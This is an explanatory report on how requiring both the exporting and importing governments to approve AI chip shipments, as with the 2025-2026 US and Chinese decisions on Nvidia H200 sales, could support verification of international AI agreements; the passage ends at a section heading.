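# Importing-state approval of AI chip shipments and its use in verifying international AI agreements

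## What does it mean for both states to approve a chip shipment?

Importing-state approval of AI chip shipments means that the receiving country's government must agree to a delivery before it can go ahead. Usually only the supplier state controls such shipments, by granting or refusing an export licence. In 2026, however, the United States began to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and Chinese buyers found that they also needed their own government's permission. The H200 is an advanced accelerator, a processor built for training and running large AI models, and is powerful enough to fall under export controls.

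A chip shipment falls under a two-key arrangement when it needs approval from both the supplier state and the importing state. The governments may have designed the arrangement together or arrived at it without planning to, as the United States and China did. Two-key arrangements matter for compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs.

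### One shipment, from factory to data centre

The Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about ten thousand H200 chips by August 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). An order of that size starts in Taiwan, where TSMC fabricates almost all of the world's advanced logic chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the work depends on, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A government with authority over any of these firms could in principle stop the chips from being made.

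Nvidia then needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny such applications for China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. To qualify, Nvidia must certify that its total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. It must also certify that the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred users cannot rent the chips over the internet.

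Every chip must also pass through the United States before going to China, which lets customs officers and Commerce Department inspectors examine it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US eases Nvidia export restrictions H200 cleared for China under tight controls*. A 25% tariff is due on arrival in the United States. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from the batch to confirm that the chips perform as Nvidia described in the application.

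China can also block a shipment. Buyers need approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the Chinese planning body, according to a Financial Times report carried in Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. That decision can come after the US has approved the sale and the chips have been made. By the time of the report, in August 2026, the US had already cleared Chinese buyers to purchase up to 100,000 H200s each, and Nvidia had about 500,000 in stock. Customs officers can also turn chips away at the port, as China had reportedly told them to do early in 2026, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*.

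Once the chips are in the buyer's data centre, neither government can hold up the shipment. American controls still apply, and BIS reviews requests to transfer the chips within China or to another restricted country with a presumption of denial, but enforcing this rule depends on someone noticing the transfer.

### Why chips, of all things

Chips suit this kind of control because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) identifies four properties of chips that the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, lack. Large clusters of chips are detectable, since 20,000 of Nvidia's earlier H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can cut off everyone else's access to it. They are quantifiable, because anyone with access can count them and measure their speed. And few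 firms make them. By contrast, once somebody has published an algorithm, others can easily copy it and send it across borders without customs officers seeing it.

Satellites can miss smaller data centres, which is a reason to count chips at the border. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres only above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The example shipment would be right at that threshold, and an owner could stay below it by splitting the chips among several buildings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend concentrating on chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because covert sites are hard to find and advances in distributed training let many separate data centres work as one.

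### How much say does the importing state get?

Governments can involve the importing state in a transfer in several ways, some of which sound stronger than they are. The table lists them by how much power they give the importing state, from least to most.

| Form | What happens | What the importing state can do | Second key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The supplier state permits or forbids the shipment | Nothing | No; this is the first key |
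| Assurance | The recipient makes a promise about use, security or re-export | Nothing to the shipment; the promise only binds whoever gives it | No |
| Notification | The supplier state tells the importing state what is coming | Prepare, or object without legal effect | No |
| Import certificate | The importing government authorises a named shipment in a document that the exporting government must see first | Stop the shipment by withholding the document, for as long as the exporting government insists on it | Yes |
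| Prior informed consent | The supplier state sends the details and must hold the goods until the importing state agrees | Refuse, under a rule that the supplier state cannot waive alone | Yes |
| Joint approval | Both governments decide together on one application | Refuse, and bargain over quantity, user and conditions | Yes |

A chip shipment needs both states' approval only if the importing government can refuse and the chips may not move without its consent. If the chips can leave when the importing government never answers, it has only been notified, even if the paperwork calls this approval. Under prior informed consent, a procedure used in treaties on hazardous waste and chemicals, the lack of an answer should block the shipment.

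American exporters need a *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* for licensed shipments to China of computers of any value, and for most other licensed orders above $50,000. The statement is effectively an import certificate, though it can be mistaken for an assurance because it names the end user, end use, quantity and value. An official of China's commerce ministry must sign and seal it, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) general rules on such documents, the exporter may not ship until it holds a copy. The ministry could therefore block a licensed shipment by withholding its seal. This power is weak, because BIS can grant an exception when an exporter cannot obtain the document for reasons beyond its control. The statement also gives Beijing no say in the licence itself, since BIS does not consider foreign governments' recommendations when it decides.

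The strength of these documents also varies with the goods. For firearms exports, BIS asks for an import certificate if the importing country requires one. If that country's government will not issue it, the exporter can supply many of the same details on company letterhead. For several categories of goods bound for Hong Kong, the exporter must hold either a Hong Kong import licence or an official statement that the goods do not need one.

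China requires Chinese buyers to get NDRC approval for H200 purchases and can enforce this at its own border. BIS does not list that approval among its licence conditions. It is still a second approval, because the Chinese government can refuse and the chips may not enter without it. But which government requires the approval matters a great deal for verification. If the exporting government requires a certificate, both governments have the same document on file, whereas if the importing government acts alone, the exporting government may learn of the decision from news reports.

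### Four possible answers

When both governments approve a shipment, an outsider, such as a third government or an international inspectorate, knows that two authorities accepted it and can ask to compare their records. The outsider does not yet know whether any chips moved, so an approval is best read as an upper limit on what was shipped under it. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The deliveries reported in August were far smaller, about 10,000 H200s to each of two companies. Chinese approvals can also overstate the flow. In January one source told Reuters that Beijing's terms were so restrictive that customers were not turning their approvals into orders,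 according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*.

If the supplying state approves a shipment and the importing state refuses it, the importing state has turned down chips it could have had. An outsider cannot tell why from the refusal alone. Under an agreement that limited computing power, the importing state might be showing restraint, but it might also want to reserve the market for domestic chipmakers, distrust foreign hardware, or already have a less visible source of chips.

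The reverse case, with a willing importer and an unwilling supplier, raises more concern about diversion, the movement of chips to a user, place or purpose that nobody approved. Buyers want the chips, the importing government does not object, and its customs officers have little reason to search for smuggled ones.

Two refusals give the clearest evidence if something later goes wrong. If the chips turn up in the importing country anyway, they arrived against the stated decision of both governments, and a lost licence cannot explain their presence. But outsiders will seldom see two recorded refusals. A company that cannot get an export licence has no reason to ask the other government, so only the first refusal is recorded. An arrangement meant to produce evidence would need to collect both governments' answers every time.

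It would also need to show them to somebody. The American totals for China became public because a committee chairman used a statutory power to release them, and much of what outsiders know about the Chinese decisions comes from anonymous sources.

### What a second key is for

A government may require its own approval of chip imports simply to protect its own interests. This seems to be the main reason for China's approvals, since The Standard's report describes Beijing as trying to balance its need for AI chips against the growth of its domestic industry. A government with this aim doesn't need to show other states how it decides, so it can keep its criteria secret, change them from month to month and publish no count of what it approves.

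When the aim is to prevent diversion, the importing state approves a shipment partly for the supplier's benefit. BIS sets out the US procedure in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*. An American importer can obtain a certificate in which the US government tells the exporter's government that the goods will enter the US economy and will leave only under US export rules. If the exporter's government also wants a delivery confirmation stating what arrived, US customs certifies one. In 2015, as Visual Compliance's *Revisions to Support Document Requirements for License Applications* describes, BIS stopped requiring its own licence applicants to collect equivalent documents from foreign governments. For preventing diversion, the record needs to reach only the supplier's government.

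Proving compliance with an agreement requires much more. The record has to reach the other parties, or a body they trust. It has to cover every shipment, including those both governments would prefer to keep secret, and the entries have to add up to a total. The incentives also change. A supplier worried about diversion and an importer tempted by it have opposed interests, so each one's record is a check on the other's. But two allies who want to hide a build-up share an interest, and their records could match even if both were false.

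An importing state can refuse to approve shipments to help its own chip manufacturers, and this can be mistaken for restraint in acquiring chips. Its imports would fall, but its factories would make up the difference.

### The sum that someone has to check

Verification, in Scher and Thiergart's sense, covers the processes and tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Suppose the rule is a limit on how much computing power each party may hold. For any one type of chip, the quantity to check is then a piece of bookkeeping:

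chips held now = chips held at the start + home production + imports − exports − chips destroyed or scrapped

Requiring both states to approve a shipment covers only lawful imports and exports. It reveals nothing about chips a state produces at home or chips that already exist when the arrangement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, and its catalogue of large data centres accounts for the location of only 15%. Even a perfect record of new shipments would therefore start from a very incomplete baseline.

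A limit would first affect new chips, and tracking them is one of the three tasks into which Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement. The others are finding hidden chips and making sure that monitored ones aren't used for anything forbidden. They compared eight proposals for such agreements. For new chips, they list export controls, production tracking and location registries, among other measures, but no requirement that the importing state consent. That leaves open whether a second approval would make the import figure more trustworthy than an export licence alone does, and how much of the total would remain hidden even if it did.

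## What happened when Washington and Beijing both had to approve H200 sales?

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the export of nearly 880,000 advanced accelerators to Chinese companies. By November, China had probably let in a few tens of thousands. About 600,000 more were reportedly in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China but which is outside the border where Beijing controls imports. Each government had a veto over the same chips and used it, but the published figures do not give a single consistent account of where the chips went.

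### The American conditions

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The H200 came out in 2023 and is a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell line (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Nvidia still could not sell Blackwell chips to China. In return, the US government would take 25% of the H200 sales.

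The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Several of the conditions protect American buyers. Nvidia must show that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that making chips for China will not use up factory capacity that American customers need. The cap on Chinese sales is cumulative: the total processing power Nvidia exports to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers since the model went on sale. A chip with a long sales history therefore gets a larger allowance than a new one.

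Customer screening covers remote users as well as the buyer. The Chinese data centre must describe how it will prevent barred users from accessing the chips remotely, and Nvidia must give BIS a list of intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to users not disclosed in the licence application. The laboratory that tests each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no stake in the sale. None of the rule's nine requirements of this kind calls for anything from the Chinese government.

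The rule relaxes the policy only for exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped H200s directly from the factory in Taiwan to China, BIS would still presume denial. That is why the chips must pass through the US first, which also let the administration collect its 25%. Trump had spoken of a share of sales, but the government collected the money as a tariff. A law firm's account on JD Supra calls this the Section 232 action, after the trade law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. The government probably used a tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

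The tariff also matters for verification because customs officers collect it on chips that arrive, so the US government should have a count of chip movements separate from its count of licences. If the government released that count, readers could answer several of the questions below.

### Licensed but not delivered

China's first responses were mixed. In mid-January, customs officers were reportedly told to keep H200s out. Late in the month, during a visit by Huang, Beijing gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy the chips, on terms that one source called too restrictive for customers to place orders. Washington already knew of China's reluctance. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS issued its rule, cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip.

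In February David Peters, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, told a House committee that as far as he knew no H200s had yet gone to Chinese customers, Firstpost reported. By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy, still without a delivery. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the same committee that shipments had started but amounted to "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Kessler's department had by then cleared three more buyers for Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. (AMD is Nvidia's American rival, and its MI325X falls under the same rule as the H200.)

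For about half a year, then, any estimate of Chinese imports based on American approvals would have been wrong by almost the entire amount.

### The records that Congress released

In December 2025, two senior Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, asked the Commerce Department to disclose any approvals, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers want US to disclose any approvals of Nvidia H200 China licences*. The department later gave Congress a confidential list of applications and their status. The public first saw figures on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records covering December to May.

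BIS had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send, or roughly one in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS said it had told Congress about denials as well as approvals, but the published summaries do not show how many of the other 2.5 million chips were denied and how many were still awaiting a decision.

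The approved total includes AMD's equivalent chip, so it overstates the number of H200s by an unknown amount. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These 272,000 chips make up 31% of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences.

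These are approvals, and as of 11 May the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". But when Inquisitr paraphrased Chris McGuire, a former US official who criticised the licences, it described the 31% as a share of the chips "sent to China".

Earlier press reports described about ten approved firms, each with permission for up to 100,000 chips. The released total averages 88,000 per firm across ten firms, which is roughly consistent with those reports. Tencent's 150,000 is over the limit, but that figure includes its subsidiaries and may include AMD chips. BIS decides on individual applications, so one buyer can hold several approvals through different subsidiaries or suppliers. A count of licences would therefore be higher than a count of buyers, even if both were correct.

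It is harder to tell how much checking preceded each approval. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had found that their offices were empty. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales to them, only that it would be a grave concern if it had.

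At about the same time, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said that in some cases Kessler told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc. BIS replied that it consults several agencies on its decisions, and Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Neither statement contradicts the allegation, since officials can consult an agency and then overrule it. The stock analyst Stacy Rasgon took the approval rate of one in four as a sign that BIS was not approving everything. The rate is some evidence of that, but companies that expect cuts may ask for more than they need.

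If the account of pressure is right, a licence is poor evidence that anyone looked closely at the end user, because the approval was rushed. It is still a reliable record of how many chips BIS permitted.

### What Beijing let in

Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The total might stay below 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, which means running trained models for users. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) summarises The Information's reporting of these details.

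The August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, about 10,000 chips each, were the first sizable ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its US-approved chips outside mainland China. A company with permission from BIS to buy 100,000 chips could therefore bring in perhaps a tenth of them.

By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to a 5 November report carried by AsiaOne. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes. The NDRC, the industry ministry, Nvidia and the Hong Kong government did not answer Reuters' questions.

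Three people told Reuters that small quantities of the chips had still reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they did not say how many. People who smuggle AI chips into China are usually evading the exporting country's controls. Some of these buyers may also have been evading China's, because BIS had licensed the H200 and Beijing was holding it back. Prices suggest strong demand. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. They wanted more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which BIS had not licensed for China.

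Imports were low even though Chinese companies wanted the chips and the American government had approved a large number of them. The NDRC was the main obstacle for most of the year.

### One chip, two borders

American export rules have counted Hong Kong as part of China since December 2020, when BIS stopped treating it as a separate destination. This is presumably why the January rule mentions Macau by name but not Hong Kong. Once an H200 that Nvidia has sent from the United States is in a Hong Kong warehouse, BIS considers the chip to have reached China and Nvidia to have used its export licence.

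Beijing would not yet count the same chip as an import, because Hong Kong runs its own customs and the mainland's import controls apply when goods cross from Hong Kong into the rest of the country. If an American official counted the chip as an export and an NDRC official did not count it as an import, both would be correct. If the figure of 600,000 is right, and all those chips left the United States under licence, accurate records on the two sides could differ by that number.

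Nvidia's accounts don't settle the matter, since the company reports revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong together.

The two governments' conditions may have led companies to send the chips to Hong Kong. Beijing told companies to keep most of them off the mainland. A company like ByteDance might have preferred a data centre in Malaysia, but BIS keeps a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department also acted against Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips there. The case-by-case policy applies only to users located in China or Macau. Very few places count as China under the US rules and as outside the mainland under Beijing's, and Hong Kong is the obvious one. This explanation is inferred from the rules, and no official has given it as the reason for the stockpile.

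Chips stuck there are also hard to resell or send elsewhere. If the NDRC rejects the intended buyer, selling the chips to another company in China counts as an in-country transfer, which BIS also presumes it will deny. Sending them to a third country counts as a re-export, and BIS applies the same presumption if the new user is Chinese-owned.

A monitor comparing American exports with Chinese imports would need to know all this before drawing conclusions from any gap between them. The obvious fix is to agree on which border to count shipments at, or to have Hong Kong report its own stock separately. Without one of these, the two figures would routinely differ by a large amount for innocent reasons, and a monitor would not notice if a few thousand chips went missing between the warehouse and the mainland.

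### How many chips is $2.4 billion?

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. She added that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

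Converting the $2.4 billion sales figure into an estimated number of chips gives a check on the reports from anonymous sources. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites the result of a university tender on 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. At about 6.6 yuan to the dollar, that is $66,000 per card, and $2.4 billion would buy 36,000 cards. But the order was tiny and chips were scarce, so Nvidia's price to ByteDance was probably much lower. If, as the server quotes suggest, an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan before prices tripled, each chip accounted for at most $38,000, and $2.4 billion would buy about 63,000. Even at $24,000 a chip, well below either price, it would buy only 100,000.

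A range of 36,000 to 100,000 H200s is therefore reasonable, and the true number is probably in the upper half. It would be somewhat lower if the sales included other Hopper chips.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips that companies asked to send to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| 879,868 | Chips that BIS approved from those requests | Inquisitr |
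| Under 200,000 | H200s that Beijing might approve in total, as of July | AsiaOne |
| About 600,000 | H200s in Hong Kong in early November | AsiaOne |
| About 10,000 each | H200s that several Chinese companies had received by November | AsiaOne |
| $2.4 billion, or about 36,000 to 100,000 chips | Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October | AsiaOne; the conversion to chips is an estimate |

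The sales fit the deliveries fairly well. If five or six companies had each received 10,000 chips, the total would be 50,000 to 60,000. Kessler's "very few" in mid-July also fits, because the quarter began in late July and most of the deliveries would fall within it.

The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion in sales, which would mean a price of only $4,000 per chip. If the 600,000 figure is right, either most of the chips were unsold or the sales appear elsewhere in Nvidia's accounts. The stockpile may largely consist of the 500,000 or so H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in August, moved closer to their buyers in the hope of an approval. Yet Nvidia described what it had sent under the programme as "limited shipments", according to Inquisitr, which would be an odd description of 600,000 chips, about two-thirds of everything BIS had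 approved, including AMD's share. The two anonymous sources may have overstated the number. American tariff records and Hong Kong customs records could settle the question, but neither are public.

Kress did not say why Nvidia stopped or whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusals could explain it, because there is little point in shipping more chips to a full warehouse, and so could the growing attention from Congress. Huang had resigned the week before that call, but by 1 December he was chief executive again and spent twelve hours answering lawmakers' questions, as Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reported. The halt may not last long now that he has returned, since an interim chief executive announced it.

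### Why did Beijing hold back?

The usual explanation is that Beijing wants to depend less on American technology and to keep customers for its own chipmakers. The July guidance supports this, since officials allowed the H200 for training, where Chinese chips cannot yet match it, but steered companies towards domestic chips for inference, where the gap matters less. The order to keep most of the chips off the mainland also fits, because it leaves demand from mainland data centres to Chinese suppliers.

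Chinese suspicion that Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls may have played a part, but on its own it explains the pattern less well. If officials had believed that a foreign power could switch off the H200 or spy through it, they would have had good reason to keep it out of the training of the country's leading models, yet that was the only use they allowed. They may have judged the risk tolerable at 10,000 chips per company.

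Beijing may also have withheld import approval so that it could offer it later as a bargaining concession, as the American permission itself came out of trade negotiations. That motive is a guess from the timing, and nobody cited in the reports gives it as the reason.

All these explanations are hard to reconcile with Chinese orders for a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export limits. By October, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had together ordered over three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, over fourteen times the licensed Hopper sales for the quarter. The orders may not be filled, and Beijing may yet block these cards too. But if it lets them in, its policy is aimed less at American chips in general than at particular chips and uses. The orders also show that the H200 figures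 alone are a poor measure of China's computing power. Because the RTX cards comply with the export limits, they would presumably need no American licence and would not appear in records like those the committee released.

If Sacks and the people who spoke to Reuters were both right, Washington approved the sales to hold back the Chinese chip industry that Beijing was trying to help by refusing them. Sacks argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called that idea a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. When BIS issued the January rule, Kessler said in the BIS announcement *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to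 China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

No public evidence suggests that the two governments agreed on the purpose of their approvals, or that either showed the other its decisions. The End-User Statement could have linked their records, but China's commerce ministry puts its seal on that statement, while the NDRC decides on H200 purchases. The committee's announcement does not mention End-User Statements. Nvidia and its customers probably knew more about where the chips were than either government did, because they had to deal with both.

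## What do other importing governments approve or promise today?

Few importing governments other than China's can stop a shipment of AI chips that the United States is willing to sell. The US government has usually asked them for a promise covering a whole country or company, with each delivery left to the exporter and the buyer. India and Malaysia have their own permit rules, but India's cover servers rather than chips as such, and Malaysia's apply when chips leave the country.

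### A promise worth 50,000 chips

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule extended US licensing of advanced accelerators to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers from eighteen close allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could get chips in any quantity. Buyers from China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country received a quota.

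BIS set that quota in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) at 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, puts the quota at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Once BIS had licensed that much for a country, it would deny further applications.

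A government could have doubled its country's quota, to about 100,000 chips, by giving assurances to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these only in outline, as aligning the government's policies on export control, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. A government that declined would have kept its country's quota at 50,000 chips, so it had some influence over the total. But it would have had no say over which companies received the chips and could not have blocked an order.

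BIS set up a public dashboard, on its page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that would have shown each country's quota and how much processing power BIS had licensed against it. There is no comparable public record for the Chinese licences.

Still, the dashboard would have been a poor guide to how many chips a country had. BIS called the quota a limit on the installed base but measured it by licences, which can far exceed deliveries, as they did for the H200. The quota also left out small orders. A single buyer could receive about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, so thirty such buyers could together have received more than the national quota in one year. Large data-centre companies could apply for a trusted status with its own allowance, up to 320,000 chips over two years for a company serving one country, which is more than six times that country's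 quota. BIS could ask the host government for assurances before granting the status but did not have to.

No country ever used the scheme. When BIS published the rule, its list of governments that had given assurances was empty. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

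### What the Gulf states undertook

By then the Trump administration was negotiating with Gulf buyers directly. In November 2025 it authorised sales to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and to Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell chips.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was discussing those requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. The recipients therefore report to the supplier state, which also does the checking. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the terms are. Two months later, the Middle East Institute was still raising the idea of publicising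 them in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026).

The two governments' promises are harder to establish. A US document seen by Alper and Nellis of Reuters in March 2026 indicates that Saudi Arabia had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, but the wording of those assurances is not public. For the UAE, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) lists the removal of Huawei equipment and a commitment to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. An inspector could check the removal by walking round a data centre, but the investment has no bearing on where the chips are.

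In these cases, a company's promise is close to a government's, because Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. If either company broke its conditions, the US would probably raise the matter with the Saudi or UAE government.

In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for AI chips going to the UAE government and to approved companies there. The approved companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Commerce's stated reasons included Emirati help against Iran and the size of the UAE's trade with and investment in the United States. The same package also eased exports of military equipment, satellites and, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Commerce loosens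 export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, oil and gas technology.

MGX, a state-backed investment firm, did not get the same exemption, but BIS promised a favourable review of applications involving it. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family.

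The July change made chips harder to count, because a licence application shows in advance how many chips are going to whom. Without it, the US government must rely on customs filings and any reports the companies still owe. The UAE did not introduce its own approval to replace the licence. The exemption is limited, because since November 2026 exporters anywhere have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 chips at the Diffusion Rule's conversion rate.

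### The draft that would have brought host governments in

For a few weeks in early 2026, the Commerce Department considered giving host governments a formal role in the largest sales. In late February it sent other agencies a draft rule that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The draft also set stricter requirements for recipients of larger orders.

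Orders of fewer than 1,000 chips could have been exempt from licensing if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government. US export control officials could also have visited installations of up to 200,000 chips. For still larger orders, Alper and Nellis reported that officials were considering requiring investment in American data centres or security guarantees.

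The trade publication TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, described the top level differently. If one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have had to take part in the approval, and only allies offering both security commitments and matching investment would have qualified.

This is as close as any reported US proposal comes to joint approval, but how close depends on what the host government had to do. If it only had to sign commitments, it would have been giving an assurance. It could still have blocked the sale by refusing to sign, much as an importing government can withhold an import certificate. But a government that signs once for a data centre has no say over later shipments, whereas one that issues import certificates decides on each order. The threshold would also have excluded most sales, and a company could have stayed below it by spreading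 200,000 chips over several countries.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, thought the rule could help against diversion to China. He also worried that its global reach meant the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The investment demand gives that worry some support, since spending money on data centres in the United States does not help stop chips abroad from being diverted.

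The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March. "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft," an American official told Freifeld. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the official notice gave no reason for the withdrawal. The department had earlier spoken of turning its Gulf agreements into a general policy. The restrictions that BIS issued in November rely on American licences and give the host government no role.

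### A seal from Beijing

China's End-User Statement is stronger than any of these promises, because an exporter normally cannot ship without it. China's commerce ministry puts its seal on the statement before the goods leave, so it is not evidence that they arrived. The statement also names the end user, and a 2004 understanding allows American officials to check on Chinese end users when accompanied by officials from the ministry.

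As worded, the US requirement covers accelerators. A server full of H200s counts as a computer, and three H200s shipped on their own would exceed the $50,000 threshold at any plausible price. It is unknown whether exporters have obtained sealed statements for their H200 orders. The January 2026 rule did not list the statement among its special conditions, but it would not have needed to repeat a general requirement. A missing seal could explain why some approved chips had not shipped by May, though nobody has reported this.

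If the ministry did seal the forms, one Chinese authority was vouching for purchases that another, the NDRC, was holding back. The NDRC may also have made approval conditional on buying domestic chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite reports of a "70:30" ratio between domestic and foreign products. They doubt that the US can do much checking after delivery, since owners can redirect chips inside China and shell companies can hide the real user. A sealed statement would at least show what the Chinese government had accepted in writing.

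### Permits in Malaysia and India

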